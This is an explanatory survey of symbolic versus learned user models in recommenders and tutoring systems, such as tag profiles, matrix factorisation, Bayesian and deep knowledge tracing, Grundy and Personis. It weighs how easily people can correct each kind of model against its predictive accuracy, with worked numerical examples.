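# Symbolic and learned user models: correctability against predictive accuracy

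## What a user model is and what it takes to correct one

A user model is what a computer system stores about one person in order to predict or serve that person. Film and shopping services use user models to choose recommendations, tutoring programs to track what a student knows, and AI assistants to carry facts about someone from one conversation to the next. A symbolic user model consists of separate statements with stated meanings, such as rules, weighted tags or skill estimates, each of which a person can read and change. A learned user model consists of numbers fitted to the person's behaviour, and the individual numbers have no stated meaning. Researchers dispute both parts of the common belief that symbolic models are easier to correct and learned models predict better, partly because "correct" and "predict" can each mean several things.

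### One mistake, stored two ways

Suppose a guest borrows someone's account on a film service for a weekend, watches horror films and rates them highly. On Monday the service recommends more horror films to the account's owner, who dislikes them.

Mistakes like this are common. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues, 2014) examined about 54,000 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each and identified, with high confidence, 4,072 that more than one person used. A viewer interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) blamed irrelevant recommendations on a relative who used the same account. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019) gives as the typical case a shopping site that treats a gift purchase as a sign of the buyer's own taste.

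In a symbolic model, the user can find the specific entry that is wrong. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) describes a recommender whose user model is a list of weighted tags. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and a tag's weight is the mean of the person's ratings for films with that tag. Suppose the owner once rated a horror film −0.6, and the guest then rates three more at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. The weight for "horror" rises from −0.6 to 0.5, and the system can generate a sentence saying that the user likes films with that tag. The owner can change the weight to −1 or remove the tag from the model.

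*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes a learned model that gives every user and every film an embedding, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. To predict how far a user's rating will fall above or below a film's average, the system takes the dot product of the two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. In the weekend example, suppose each list has only two numbers, with (0.5, −0.5) for the owner and (0.6, 0.8) for a horror film. The dot product is 0.5 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.8 = −0.1, so the system predicts that the owner will rate the film a little below its average.

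The guest rates that film a full point above average, so the prediction was off by 1.1, and the fitting procedure moves the owner's embedding a small step towards the film's, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, the owner's embedding becomes roughly (0.57, −0.41), and the prediction for the film rises from −0.10 to 0.01. The prediction for a courtroom drama at (1, 0), which the guest never opened, also rises, from 0.50 to 0.57. Neither of the owner's two numbers represents horror alone, so the owner can't correct the model by overwriting one of them. The owner can delete or re-rate the guest's films and wait for the system to refit. Balog and colleagues complain that most recommenders allow little more than this.

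### Reading the state and following the rule

Calling a user model "symbolic" or "learned" conflates whether a person can read its stored state with whether a person can follow the rule that turns that state into a prediction. Four systems that come up repeatedly in this literature each have a different combination of these two properties.

| System | Stored state | Readable? | Rule for predicting | Followable? |
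|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) | One probability of mastery per named skill | Yes | Short probability formula | Yes |
| Text profile with a language model | A paragraph in ordinary language | Yes | A neural network's weights | No |
| Matrix factorisation | An embedding | No | Multiply and add | Yes, as arithmetic |
| Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) | A neural network's hidden state | No | A neural network's weights | No |

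Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is used in tutoring software to estimate what a student knows from the sequence of right and wrong answers. It keeps a probability of mastery for each skill and revises it after every answer. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) lists four parameters per skill: the chance that the student had mastered it at the outset, the chance of moving from non-mastery to mastery, the chance of guessing right without mastery, and the chance of slipping, or answering wrong despite mastery. A teacher can check a prediction on paper. If the probability of mastery is 0.6, the chance of a slip is 10% and the chance of a lucky guess is 20%, then the chance of a right answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

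Anyone can read a text profile. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one language model condenses a person's reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and another, a fine-tuned GPT-2, predicts a rating from that profile. But nobody can trace how GPT-2 gets from the profile to the rating, and this can matter when someone edits the profile. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to film-watchers' profiles saying that the user did not want a certain kind of film. Under one of their two ranking methods, which compared an embedding of the profile with embeddings of the film descriptions, the unwanted films moved up. Presumably, mentioning the topic made the profile's embedding more similar to those of the unwanted films, even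 though the sentence said "not".

Matrix factorisation is the reverse case, because its arithmetic is simple but its numbers have no labels. The "no" in the table needs some qualification, since Koren and colleagues could interpret the leading dimensions of the Netflix data. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads. But they also allow for dimensions that nobody can interpret, and a user who sees 0.57 as the fourteenth number in a list learns nothing from it.

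DKT gives a teacher neither kind of access. It predicts a student's next answer from the hidden state of a neural network, a set of internal values that the model updates at each interaction (Girard, Pinto and colleagues, 2026, *RegKT*). For 50 skills, BKT needs 200 parameters, while Khajah and colleagues put DKT, with 200 hidden units, at roughly 250,000. According to *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021), none of those parameters corresponds to a meaningful quantity, and according to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), one cannot read a student's level of mastery off the hidden state. A teacher can read the probability of success that DKT outputs for each exercise, but overwriting that prediction would not change the hidden state.

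Whether a user model is symbolic doesn't depend on where its values come from. Balog and colleagues compute their tag weights from ratings, and developers routinely fit BKT's four parameters to student data. Both models count as symbolic because each number has a name and a person who knows better can dispute it.

### Five steps of a correction

Correctability is how easily a person can find a mistake in a user model, change it, and have the change take effect and last. An older research term, scrutability, has much of the same meaning. It refers to designs that let users inspect a user model and tell the system that the model is wrong. Few researchers have focused mainly on scrutability. Jannach and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 papers on explanation in advice-giving systems, seven of which focused on it.

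Correctability can be split into five steps. The person has to see the model's state, recognise the error in it and change it, and the change then has to alter what the system does and survive later updates. A design can do well on some of these steps and fail completely on others. *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction between opening a user model (showing it), scrutinising it (letting people edit it) and explaining it (showing how the system inferred it).

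A list on a screen may not show users everything the recommender uses. The sentences that Balog and colleagues generate leave out the exact weights, which the recommender uses. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system deployed at Meta that shows Instagram and Facebook users a ranked selection of their inferred interests in plain words but uses a larger set. Users can't see errors outside that selection.

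Recognising an error takes some knowledge that only the user has. When 393 people rated 7,261 of the interests that CLEAR displayed, they accepted about 88.5% as accurate. Of the ones they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without any personal interest in it and 29% reflected passing interests. They had viewed the content, but the inference from viewing to liking was wrong, and nobody could have learned that from the log alone. Attaching evidence to each entry ought to help, since "horror, because of three films last Saturday" would remind the owner of the guest. Judy Kay's group at the University of Sydney worked on this early. ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction* describes their format for user models, which keeps the sources behind each conclusion so that an interface can show them to the user.

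A user model's state is easy to change if it is a tag and close to impossible to change if it is an embedding. Text is almost as easy to change as a tag, provided there isn't too much of it. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) require a profile short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly. They acknowledge that a longer profile could capture more of a person's taste, but fewer people would read it to the end.

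Whether the change alters the system's behaviour depends on what else feeds the predictor. In a bottleneck design, all information about the user reaches the predictor through the readable part. Any other route is a bypass. If the film service shows its customers a list of tags but also keeps an embedding fitted to their viewing, a customer can delete "horror" from the list and still get horror recommendations because of the embedding. Guo and colleagues therefore define legibility and steerability separately, and count a system as steerable only if an accepted edit enters the state used to serve recommendations and measurably changes what people then receive.

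A correction also has to survive later updates to the model. Suppose the owner sets the horror weight to −1 and the service recomputes all weights overnight. The guest's ratings are still on file, so the mean is still 0.5 and the new weight overwrites the correction. Netflix explains on its help pages that a member's viewing supersedes the titles the member picked on joining, and that recent viewing outweighs older viewing. Under a rule like that, the effect of a guest's weekend of viewing fades by itself, but so would corrections if the rule applied to them. CLEAR avoids this by storing explicit additions and removals separately from the inferred interests and giving them precedence until the user changes them. The risk is that tastes change and an instruction from years ago becomes wrong.

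### Measuring predictive accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how well a system forecasts held-out behaviour. Developers measure it by hiding part of the record, such as the next film watched or the next exercise answered, and comparing the system's forecast with what happened. Three families of measures matter when comparing symbolic and learned models.

Rating error is the gap between predicted and actual ratings. If a system predicts 4 and 3 stars and the user gives 5 and 3, the errors are 1 and 0. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.5, and the root mean square error (RMSE) is √0.5, or about 0.71. RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares the errors before averaging them.

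NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores a ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the items a user wants are nearer the top. In its simplest form, each wanted item adds 1/log₂(*k* + 1), where *k* is its position, and NDCG is the sum of these values divided by the highest possible sum. If the only two wanted films are in positions 1 and 3, the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The highest possible sum, with the films in positions 1 and 2, is 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92.

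AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. If a tutor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two exercises the student then answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two the student gets wrong, three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75. Zhou and colleagues also use AUC to test whether an edit worked. The positive cases are then films with the edited tag, and the AUC should rise or fall as the user asked.

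A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a user rated four films 3, 4, 4 and 5. A system that predicts 4 for all of them has a mean absolute error of only 0.5 but cannot rank them. This problem also occurs in practice. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), which repeats the work of Ramos and colleagues, attributes a weakness in ranking to training that minimised rating error.

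More fundamentally, held-out behaviour is an imperfect standard for what a person wants. If the guest comes back next month, the hidden part of the record will include more horror viewing, and the model with the mistake will score better than the corrected one. Accuracy scores also may not match people's judgements. *What Are We Optimizing For?* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2024) took four deep-learning recommenders from a leaderboard of accuracy on film ratings and had 445 MovieLens users judge the lists they produced. The users found the deep models' suggestions more novel and unexpected than those of older methods, but less accurate and less satisfying overall. Only 14% of people sent the survey answered it, and the researchers reused settings tuned on another dataset, which may have handicapped the deep models. The result is better evidence against trusting the leaderboard than against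 deep learning.

Asking people what they want does not settle the matter either. Radlinski and colleagues note that stated preferences can conflict with revealed ones, the choices people actually make, and that some statements are aspirations. Behaviour can also give conflicting evidence. Guo and colleagues found that Instagram users who had declared an interest liked videos matching it 11.55% of the time, against 9.90% for other recommendations, but skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The declarations would therefore appear to improve the feed if a developer measured likes, but to worsen it if the developer measured viewing time. Tutoring has less of this problem because a right answer to the next exercise is close to what everyone involved wants, although students sometimes guess correctly or make slips.

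### Four positions

Researchers take four broad positions on the common belief. Radlinski and colleagues argue that a recommender should work solely from a short text that its user can read and edit, because understanding and control are worth the constraint. Koren and colleagues favour learned models, on the grounds that factors inferred from behaviour capture aspects of taste that hand-built profiles miss, and generally predict better. Khajah and colleagues see no necessary conflict, at least in tutoring, since BKT with a few interpretable extensions predicted as well as DKT. Guo and colleagues combine the two approaches, using an editable layer of interests to steer a learned recommender whose remaining state stays hidden.

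## The case for user models that people can read and change

The proposal by Radlinski and colleagues for a profile short enough to edit is a recent version of an argument that is more than forty years old. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that infers things about people will get some of them wrong.
2. The person concerned often knows which ones.
3. If the model consists of named statements, that person can change the wrong one and leave the rest alone.
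4. So people can remove errors from a readable model at low cost.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Whether users know better depends on what the model is about, and some symbolic models are easier than others to change one statement at a time. The conclusion also assumes that a correction stays in place once someone has made it, which the list leaves out.

### Grundy and its reasons

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian might. Grundy asked new users to describe themselves in a few words. Each word it recognised activated one or more stereotypes, clusters of traits that tend to occur together, and Grundy combined these into a model of the individual. Every entry in the model had an attribute, a value, a rating from 0 to 1000 for how certain the value was, and a list of justifications. For a woman who called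 herself a feminist and an intellectual, Grundy gave piety a value of −3 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a certainty of only 423 because the stereotypes for women, feminists and intellectuals conflicted.

The justifications let the program trace its own mistakes. In a sample conversation, a user named John Greene includes "Jewish" among the words he picks to describe himself, and Grundy suggests a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. Greene says it doesn't sound good. Grundy then goes through its reasons for the choice, starting with those it rated least certain, and asks whether the problem was the character development, the romance or the politics. Greene says no each time. Grundy finds the mistake with its fourth question, whether he lacks interest in the relationship of man to God. It had inferred that interest from "Jewish" and now replaces the inference with his answer. Greene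 corrected the model by answering four questions, without having to look at it.

Rich tried Grundy on 23 people. They said that 102 of its 141 suggestions sounded good (72%), against 54 of 114 books that it picked at random (47%). The comparison probably overstates how much the user model improved the choice of books. Grundy also used the model to decide which features of a book to mention, but described the random books by random features, so part of the gain may have come from better descriptions.

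A smaller result is more relevant to correction. Grundy inferred that ten of the users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them confirmed it. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest, as many as anyone in the group, but was definitely not interested. Because those stereotypes agreed, Grundy had no sign of the error, and only the user could supply the right answer.

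Grundy meets the third premise only in part. "Jewish" had also led the program to record that Greene was politically liberal, and his answer about religion did not change that entry. He would want this if the entry was right, but if the whole stereotype fitted him badly, each wrong entry would remain until a bad suggestion exposed it. His correction could also affect other people, because Grundy applied the same stereotypes to everyone and lowered its ratings for stereotypes and trigger words that a user's answers contradicted. Rich saw this as an advantage. The stereotype for men at first predicted a taste for fast, suspenseful plots, and it drifted towards the more philosophical tastes of the male academics who used the program.

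### Storing the evidence instead of the value

Judy Kay's systems go further than Grundy by keeping the evidence itself and working out a value only when an application needs one. Her um toolkit, from 1995, attached to each piece of information a list of evidence for and against it, with the source, type and time of each item. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* describes, among other uses, a set of coaching programs that helped people learn more about their text editor. Personis, a later framework with the same design, has two basic operations. An application uses "tell" to add a piece of evidence to the list for a component of the model, such as a preference or a location. It uses "ask" to get a value; a filter then selects the evidence that the application may see, and a function called a resolver turns that evidence into an answer.

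For the film account that a guest borrowed for a weekend, the list for "horror" would hold the owner's old rating of −0.6, the guest's ratings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, and the owner's statement on Monday that they don't want horror, which might count as −1. An overnight job can't overwrite the statement, because there is no stored value to overwrite. Personis also supports queries about past states, so the owner could check what the value was before the weekend.

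Keeping the correction doesn't guarantee that the service will follow it, though. A resolver that averages all five items returns 0.2, so the service would still treat the owner as someone who mildly likes horror. A resolver that puts explicit statements first returns −1. Personis lets the application choose among the permitted resolvers, so the user controls what goes on the list, but a developer may decide how much weight the user's statements get. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, had already suggested a sensible default, which ranks direct answers from the user above inferences from behaviour, and those inferences above stereotypes. Radlinski and colleagues raise a similar possibility for text profiles, with one part for preferences the user has stated or confirmed and another for those the system has only inferred.

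Keeping the sources also lets an interface show users where an entry came from. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines a reader called Jane whose personalised newspaper shows her an item about a Flipper film. The explanation might be that she has rated several such films highly, or that she ordered some from an online service that sends data to the same user model. Guesmi and colleagues built something similar into RIMA, which recommends scientific papers. It infers researchers' interests from their own publications, and clicking on an interest brings up the publications it came from, with the term highlighted in the title or abstract.

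### Overruling a tutor

BKT, the tutoring model that keeps one probability of mastery per skill, is a good test of the argument. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) describes BKT as a hidden Markov model with two states, mastered and not mastered. The tutor can't observe which state the student is in, and the model assumes that a student who has mastered a skill never loses it.

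Let *p* be the current probability of mastery, *s* the chance of a slip, *g* the chance of a lucky guess and *t* the chance of learning the skill from one exercise. After an answer, the tutor first uses Bayes' rule to revise *p* to a new value *q*:

- after a right answer, *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]
- after a wrong answer, *q* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

It then sets the next value of *p* to *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*, because the student may have learned something from the exercise.

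Suppose a student has an estimated 0.40 probability of having mastered a skill, and the probabilities of learning, slipping and guessing are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. The student can get an exercise right by having mastered the skill and not slipping (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36), or by guessing without having mastered it (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). A right answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.775. A wrong answer means the student either slipped despite having mastered the skill (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04) or had not mastered it and did not guess correctly (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). The estimate falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077, and the learning step raises it to 0.169.

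Suppose a teacher who has watched the student solve several such problems on paper changes the 0.40 to 0.95. The tutor's forecast for the next exercise immediately rises from a 48% chance of a right answer to 86.5%. If the tutor runs a separate BKT model for each skill, as Khalid and colleagues did, its estimates for other skills stay the same. So far, the example supports the argument for readable models.

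Then the student gets the next exercise wrong. The calculation is the same as before, with 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for a slip and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for an honest failure. The estimate drops to 0.095/0.135 = 0.704, and to 0.733 after the learning step. Further wrong answers remove nearly all of the correction:

| Wrong answers since the change | Mastery if the teacher set 0.95 | Mastery if the teacher left it at 0.40 |
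|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Leaving the learning step aside, each wrong answer divides the odds of mastery by eight, because a student who has not mastered the skill is eight times as likely to fail the exercise (0.80 against 0.10). The teacher's change multiplied the odds by 28.5, from 2:3 to 19:1. Two wrong answers divide them by 64, which more than cancels the change.

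This erosion is sometimes justified. A student who has mastered the skill would slip three times in a row only once in a thousand, so the teacher may well have been mistaken. But BKT doesn't record where the 0.95 came from, and treats it as if the student's answers had produced it. The teacher may know that the student was ill that day or misread the instructions, and a single number can't represent that. If the teacher instead sets *p* = 1, both formulas return 1 whatever the student does, so no later evidence could reverse a teacher's error.

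A better design would store the teacher's judgement separately, with its source and date, and have an explicit rule for how much contrary evidence should outweigh it. Such a rule needs a distinction that Kay recommends in *Learner Control* (2001), between beliefs based on what a user volunteered and beliefs based on observing the user solve problems.

### Do users know better?

Rich built a system that took corrections, but doubted that people can describe themselves reliably. Rich cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson suggesting that people are very bad at reporting their own thought processes, and others by McGuire and Padawer-Singer in which people describing themselves tended to mention what set them apart from the group they were in. The 1983 paper adds that students don't always know what they don't know, let alone what they have wrong. These are reasons for a system to infer a lot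 and ask little, as Grundy did.

The experiments count more against some kinds of correction than others. Describing oneself accurately is harder than noticing that a particular statement is false. Grundy asked about specific reasons instead of asking "Why not?", although Rich said this was because the program could not have interpreted the replies. Radlinski and colleagues think that users may struggle to describe their tastes beyond general terms such as liking sci-fi, and suggest that people might do better choosing or editing phrases that someone else has written. The second premise therefore seems fairly safe for matters of fact and taste, since nobody knows better than the account's owner whether a guest came to stay. It is much weaker for mastery of fractions, where a short test will often be more informative than the student's opinion.

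This is why researchers on tutoring have paid so much attention to whether the student or the system has final control over the user model's contents. An open learner model is a tutoring system's user model that the student can inspect. Susan Bull and Kay did much to develop the idea. In 1995, Bull and colleagues described an early example, Mr. Collins, which let students view and change their models. Other systems only let students view them. Between these extremes are systems in which a student can add evidence, try to persuade the system to change a value, or negotiate with it until the two agree.

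Tanimoto (2005), in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*, treats student control and the validity of the model as competing objectives, and proposes carefully chosen views of the data with limited controls. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today’s learner models* is more optimistic, and proposes negotiation as a way to keep a model accurate when the data come from several sources, because the learner's side of the exchange provides further data. The two positions are compatible if the tutor treats a student's claim as one more piece of evidence. For example, if a student insists on having mastered fractions and then fails five exercises, the tutor can record both the claim and the failures.

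Students can also distort a model that they aren't allowed to edit. Kay points out that some users of WEST, an early coaching system built around a game, stopped playing properly and made moves to find out how the system worked. Any model that relied on those moves would have been wrong about what the players could do.

Kay also gives reasons for opening a learner model that don't depend on students being right about themselves. Looking at the model may help students reflect on their learning and plan what to do next, and programmers may take more care if they know that users will see the result. These reasons mainly support letting people read a model rather than edit it, since a student could benefit in these ways without changing any values.

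Kay concedes that control puts an extra load on learners, may distract them from learning, and is something many of them don't want, but replies that people should have it when they choose to, even if they might go for very long periods without using it. That seems right about the user's effort. But developers have to build and maintain the controls no matter how rarely anyone uses them, so the system can be expensive even when a correction takes the user little effort.

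### Who writes the vocabulary

A more serious objection is that somebody has to decide in advance what a symbolic model can express. John Greene first described himself to Grundy as "unconventional", "open" and "direct", and none of the three words was in its vocabulary. By the end of Rich's experiment, that vocabulary contained 153 words. The program could adjust the values and ratings in its stereotypes with experience, but it couldn't add a new attribute. Rich gives the example of a reader who dislikes a novel because the main character reminds her of her dentist. Grundy had no attribute for that, so its questions could not have revealed the real reason.

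A larger vocabulary creates a different difficulty. Kay imagines a student who finds an entry for "minuend" (the number from which another is subtracted) in a model of their own mathematical knowledge. A student who doesn't know the word can't judge whether the entry is right. Film services can mostly avoid this problem by using words that viewers use, but tutoring systems often can't, because much of what they need to represent is material the student hasn't learned yet.

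John Self, an early researcher on student models, published the paper *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* in 1988. Kay cites it among the works on using an accessible model to support reflection and planning. An incomplete model may be good enough for these purposes.

A hand-written vocabulary also contains its author's assumptions. When a new user had a female name, Grundy inferred a taste for romance and a very low tolerance for violence. Rich had written the initial stereotypes from intuition, and warned against permanently biasing a system with its designer's prejudices. Writing the model in symbols did not prevent such assumptions, but it made them easy to find. Anyone who reads the sample user model in Rich's paper can see that "WOMAN" is the only justification listed for the entry on romance, and can object to it. A learned model might pick up the same association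 from data without anyone being able to locate it.

Radlinski and colleagues propose letting people describe their tastes in their own words instead of a fixed vocabulary, so that designers don't have to foresee every category. In an invented example, a system has recorded that a user disliked *The Hangover* and a few other films, and summarises this as a dislike of romantic comedies. The user rewrites the summary to object to films about drunken behaviour and ask for "more refined romantic comedies", and the recommendations then include *Roman Holiday*.

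They also propose measuring how easy such corrections are by counting the ratings a user would have to change to get the same effect as adding or deleting one sentence. They accept that recommendations from text may at first be worse than those of the best rating-based systems, but suggest that easier editing might close the gap for people who make the effort.

This was still mostly a hope in 2022. In a feasibility study, Radlinski and colleagues gave LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, three worked examples and then short requests, such as one for funny films about space exploration. Most of its suggestions were sensible, but it also wrongly described *Se7en* as revealing the killer from the beginning. The researchers acknowledge that each request covered a single taste, whereas a real profile would have to cover all of someone's interests.

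Free text lets users store a preference that no tag covers, but they can be less sure that the system will interpret it as they intended. "Star Wars" could mean one film, a series or a whole fictional universe, and people differ in what they call funny.

### The right to rectification

Data protection law adds a different argument, because it gives people a claim to correct their data whether or not this improves the service. In 2001 Kay cited the European Community's 1995 data protection directive, which called for personal data in an "intelligible form" together with any available information about their source. Article 16 of the directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, including by means of a supplementary statement. Adding such a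 statement resembles Kay's approach of keeping the user's own account next to the other evidence.

How the right applies to inferences is less settled, and Article 16 doesn't mention them. The weight of 0.5 for horror is the correct average of the ratings on file, but it describes the account's owner wrongly. Whether it is "inaccurate" depends on whether it is supposed to summarize the ratings or describe the person. A mastery estimate of 0.40 is harder still to judge because it is a probability. Even if the student turned out to have mastered the skill all along, the tutor could still have calculated the estimate correctly.

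No single number in an embedding stands for horror, so a service that takes the right seriously has some reason to prefer named statements. That reason is limited, because the service could instead delete the guest's ratings and refit the embedding.

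## The case for user models learned from behaviour

Supporters of learned models would fix most mistakes by correcting the record of behaviour, which they think contains more useful information than any list of statements about the person. Their argument has four parts: behaviour follows patterns that no vocabulary has terms for, other people's data can fill the gaps in one person's record, the model updates as the person changes without anyone editing it, and people describe their own tastes and knowledge imperfectly.

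### What behaviour reveals

Building a good vocabulary takes a lot of work. For the internet radio service Pandora, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of characteristics, in a scheme called the Music Genome Project. Koren and colleagues describe learned factors as a computerised alternative to these hand-made "genes". Nobody has to decide in advance which characteristics matter, because the fitting procedure finds the factors that best account for people's ratings. But it needs patterns that many people share, so a learned model would have been as unlikely as Grundy to predict that a reader would dislike a character who reminded her of her dentist.

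User-written tags are cheaper than expert analysis, but they cover films unevenly. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, counted 30,745 different tags in a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings. Users had applied more than 28,000 of these to fewer than ten films each.

A rating also carries information about films the person hasn't seen, because other people have rated both. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, tested this on data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. They fitted a model to four weeks of viewing, ranked some 17,000 programmes for each household, and checked which new programmes the household watched the following week. On average, those programmes were 16.5% of the way down the list when ranked by popularity alone, and 8.4% when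 ranked by the learned model. Grundy's stereotypes also filled gaps with what was typical of other people, but only for attributes that Rich had named.

Learned models can also follow changes in taste. Koren and colleagues give the example of a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. They let the user's vector vary over time and keep the films' vectors fixed, so the viewer doesn't have to report the change. But a model that responds to new behaviour will also respond to what a weekend guest watches on the user's account.

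Göpfert and colleagues point out that when users describe their own tastes, "funny" may mean slapstick to one and dry political satire to another. To measure the effect, they merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single artificial tag, which each user applied in only one of the three senses. A model that assumed one meaning for everyone put 70.5% of film pairs in the right order, compared with 87.4% when it could infer several senses and match users to them. For "horror", whose meaning people mostly agree on, the same change brought a small gain, from 79.0% to 83.3%.

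Still, a few tags chosen by a new user can lead to better recommendations than a few ratings. In *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)*, Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2019) had 46 people, mostly students, try three versions of a film recommender. On a five-point scale, they rated recommendation quality at 3.16 when standard matrix factorisation started from ten of their ratings, and at 3.65 when a version with tags started from three tags they had picked. The version with tags scored only 3.31 when it started from the ten ratings, so most of the gain probably came from the three tags. This is evidence against relying on behaviour when a user is new, but it is weaker evidence for users with hundreds of ratings.

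### Computing a user's vector

Matrix factorisation begins by removing the parts of a rating unrelated to individual taste. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a critical viewer called Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than other people. The baseline forecast for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. If Joe gives the film five stars, the embeddings have to account for the remaining 1.1.

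The system then looks for user and film vectors whose dot products come close to these remainders. It minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, which is a constant *k* times the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the vectors. The penalty, called regularisation, discourages large values that fit a few ratings perfectly and predict others badly.

Solving for all the vectors at once is hard, but if the film vectors stay fixed, finding each user's vector is an ordinary regression problem. The system can therefore start from random vectors, solve for the users with the films fixed, solve for the films with the users fixed, and repeat. Hu and colleagues typically needed about ten rounds.

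For one user, let *V* be a table with one row for each film the user has rated, containing that film's vector, and let *r* be the list of the user's ratings after subtracting the baseline. The user's vector *u* should minimise |*r* − *Vu*|² + *k*|*u*|². Setting the derivative to zero gives (*V*′*V* + *kI*)*u* = *V*′*r*, where *V*′ is *V* with its rows and columns swapped and *I* is the identity matrix. The solution is

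*u* = (*V*′*V* + *kI*)⁻¹*V*′*r*

Suppose a user has rated a horror film with vector (1.0, 0.2), a foreign drama with vector (0.9, −0.3) and a comedy with vector (−0.2, 1.0). The user's scores, in arbitrary units above the baseline, are 2.2, 1.5 and 0.6. Then *V*′*V* has 1.85 and 1.13 on its diagonal and −0.27 elsewhere, and *V*′*r* is (3.43, 0.59). With *k* = 0, the formula gives the user vector (2, 1), which reproduces all three scores exactly. With *k* = 1, it gives (1.24, 0.43), which is closer to zero.

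The formula uses only one person's ratings, so a service can apply it to someone who wasn't in the training data. *ImplicitSLIM and How it Improves Embedding-based Collaborative Filtering* (2024) computes vectors for its test users this way. When someone deletes a rating, the service can also recompute that person's vector immediately without changing anyone else's. The deleted rating will still have a slight influence on the film vectors until the next full refit.

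### From a sequence of answers to a forecast

DKT applies the same idea to tutoring, but the order of events matters. *Back to the Basics* (2016) describes DKT's input as a list with two places for each question, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Developers often group questions by skill, in which case a tutor covering 50 skills would need 100 places. After each answer, the matching place contains a 1 and the others contain 0.

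The network combines this list with its hidden state from the previous step. In the version that *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* examines, each hidden unit has a memory value, and three "gates" between 0 and 1 control how it changes. The network computes the gates and a proposed new value from the latest answer and the previous hidden state. It then updates each unit in two steps:

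- new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × proposed value
- new hidden value = output gate × tanh(new memory), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1

Suppose a unit's memory is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.6 and the proposed value is 0.8. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.93. If the output gate is 0.7, the new hidden value is 0.7 × tanh(0.93) = 0.51. To predict the answer to a question on fractions, the network multiplies each hidden value by a weight for fractions, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Each skill has its own weights, which the network applies to the same hidden state.

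Developers fit the network's weights to the answer sequences of many students. If students who do well on fractions usually go on to do well on ratios, the network can use that connection even though nobody has entered it, whereas separate BKT models for the two skills cannot. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, divide the process into an encoder, which turns the answers into a state, and a decoder, which turns the state into predictions. They found that a simpler decoder could predict better than the original one.

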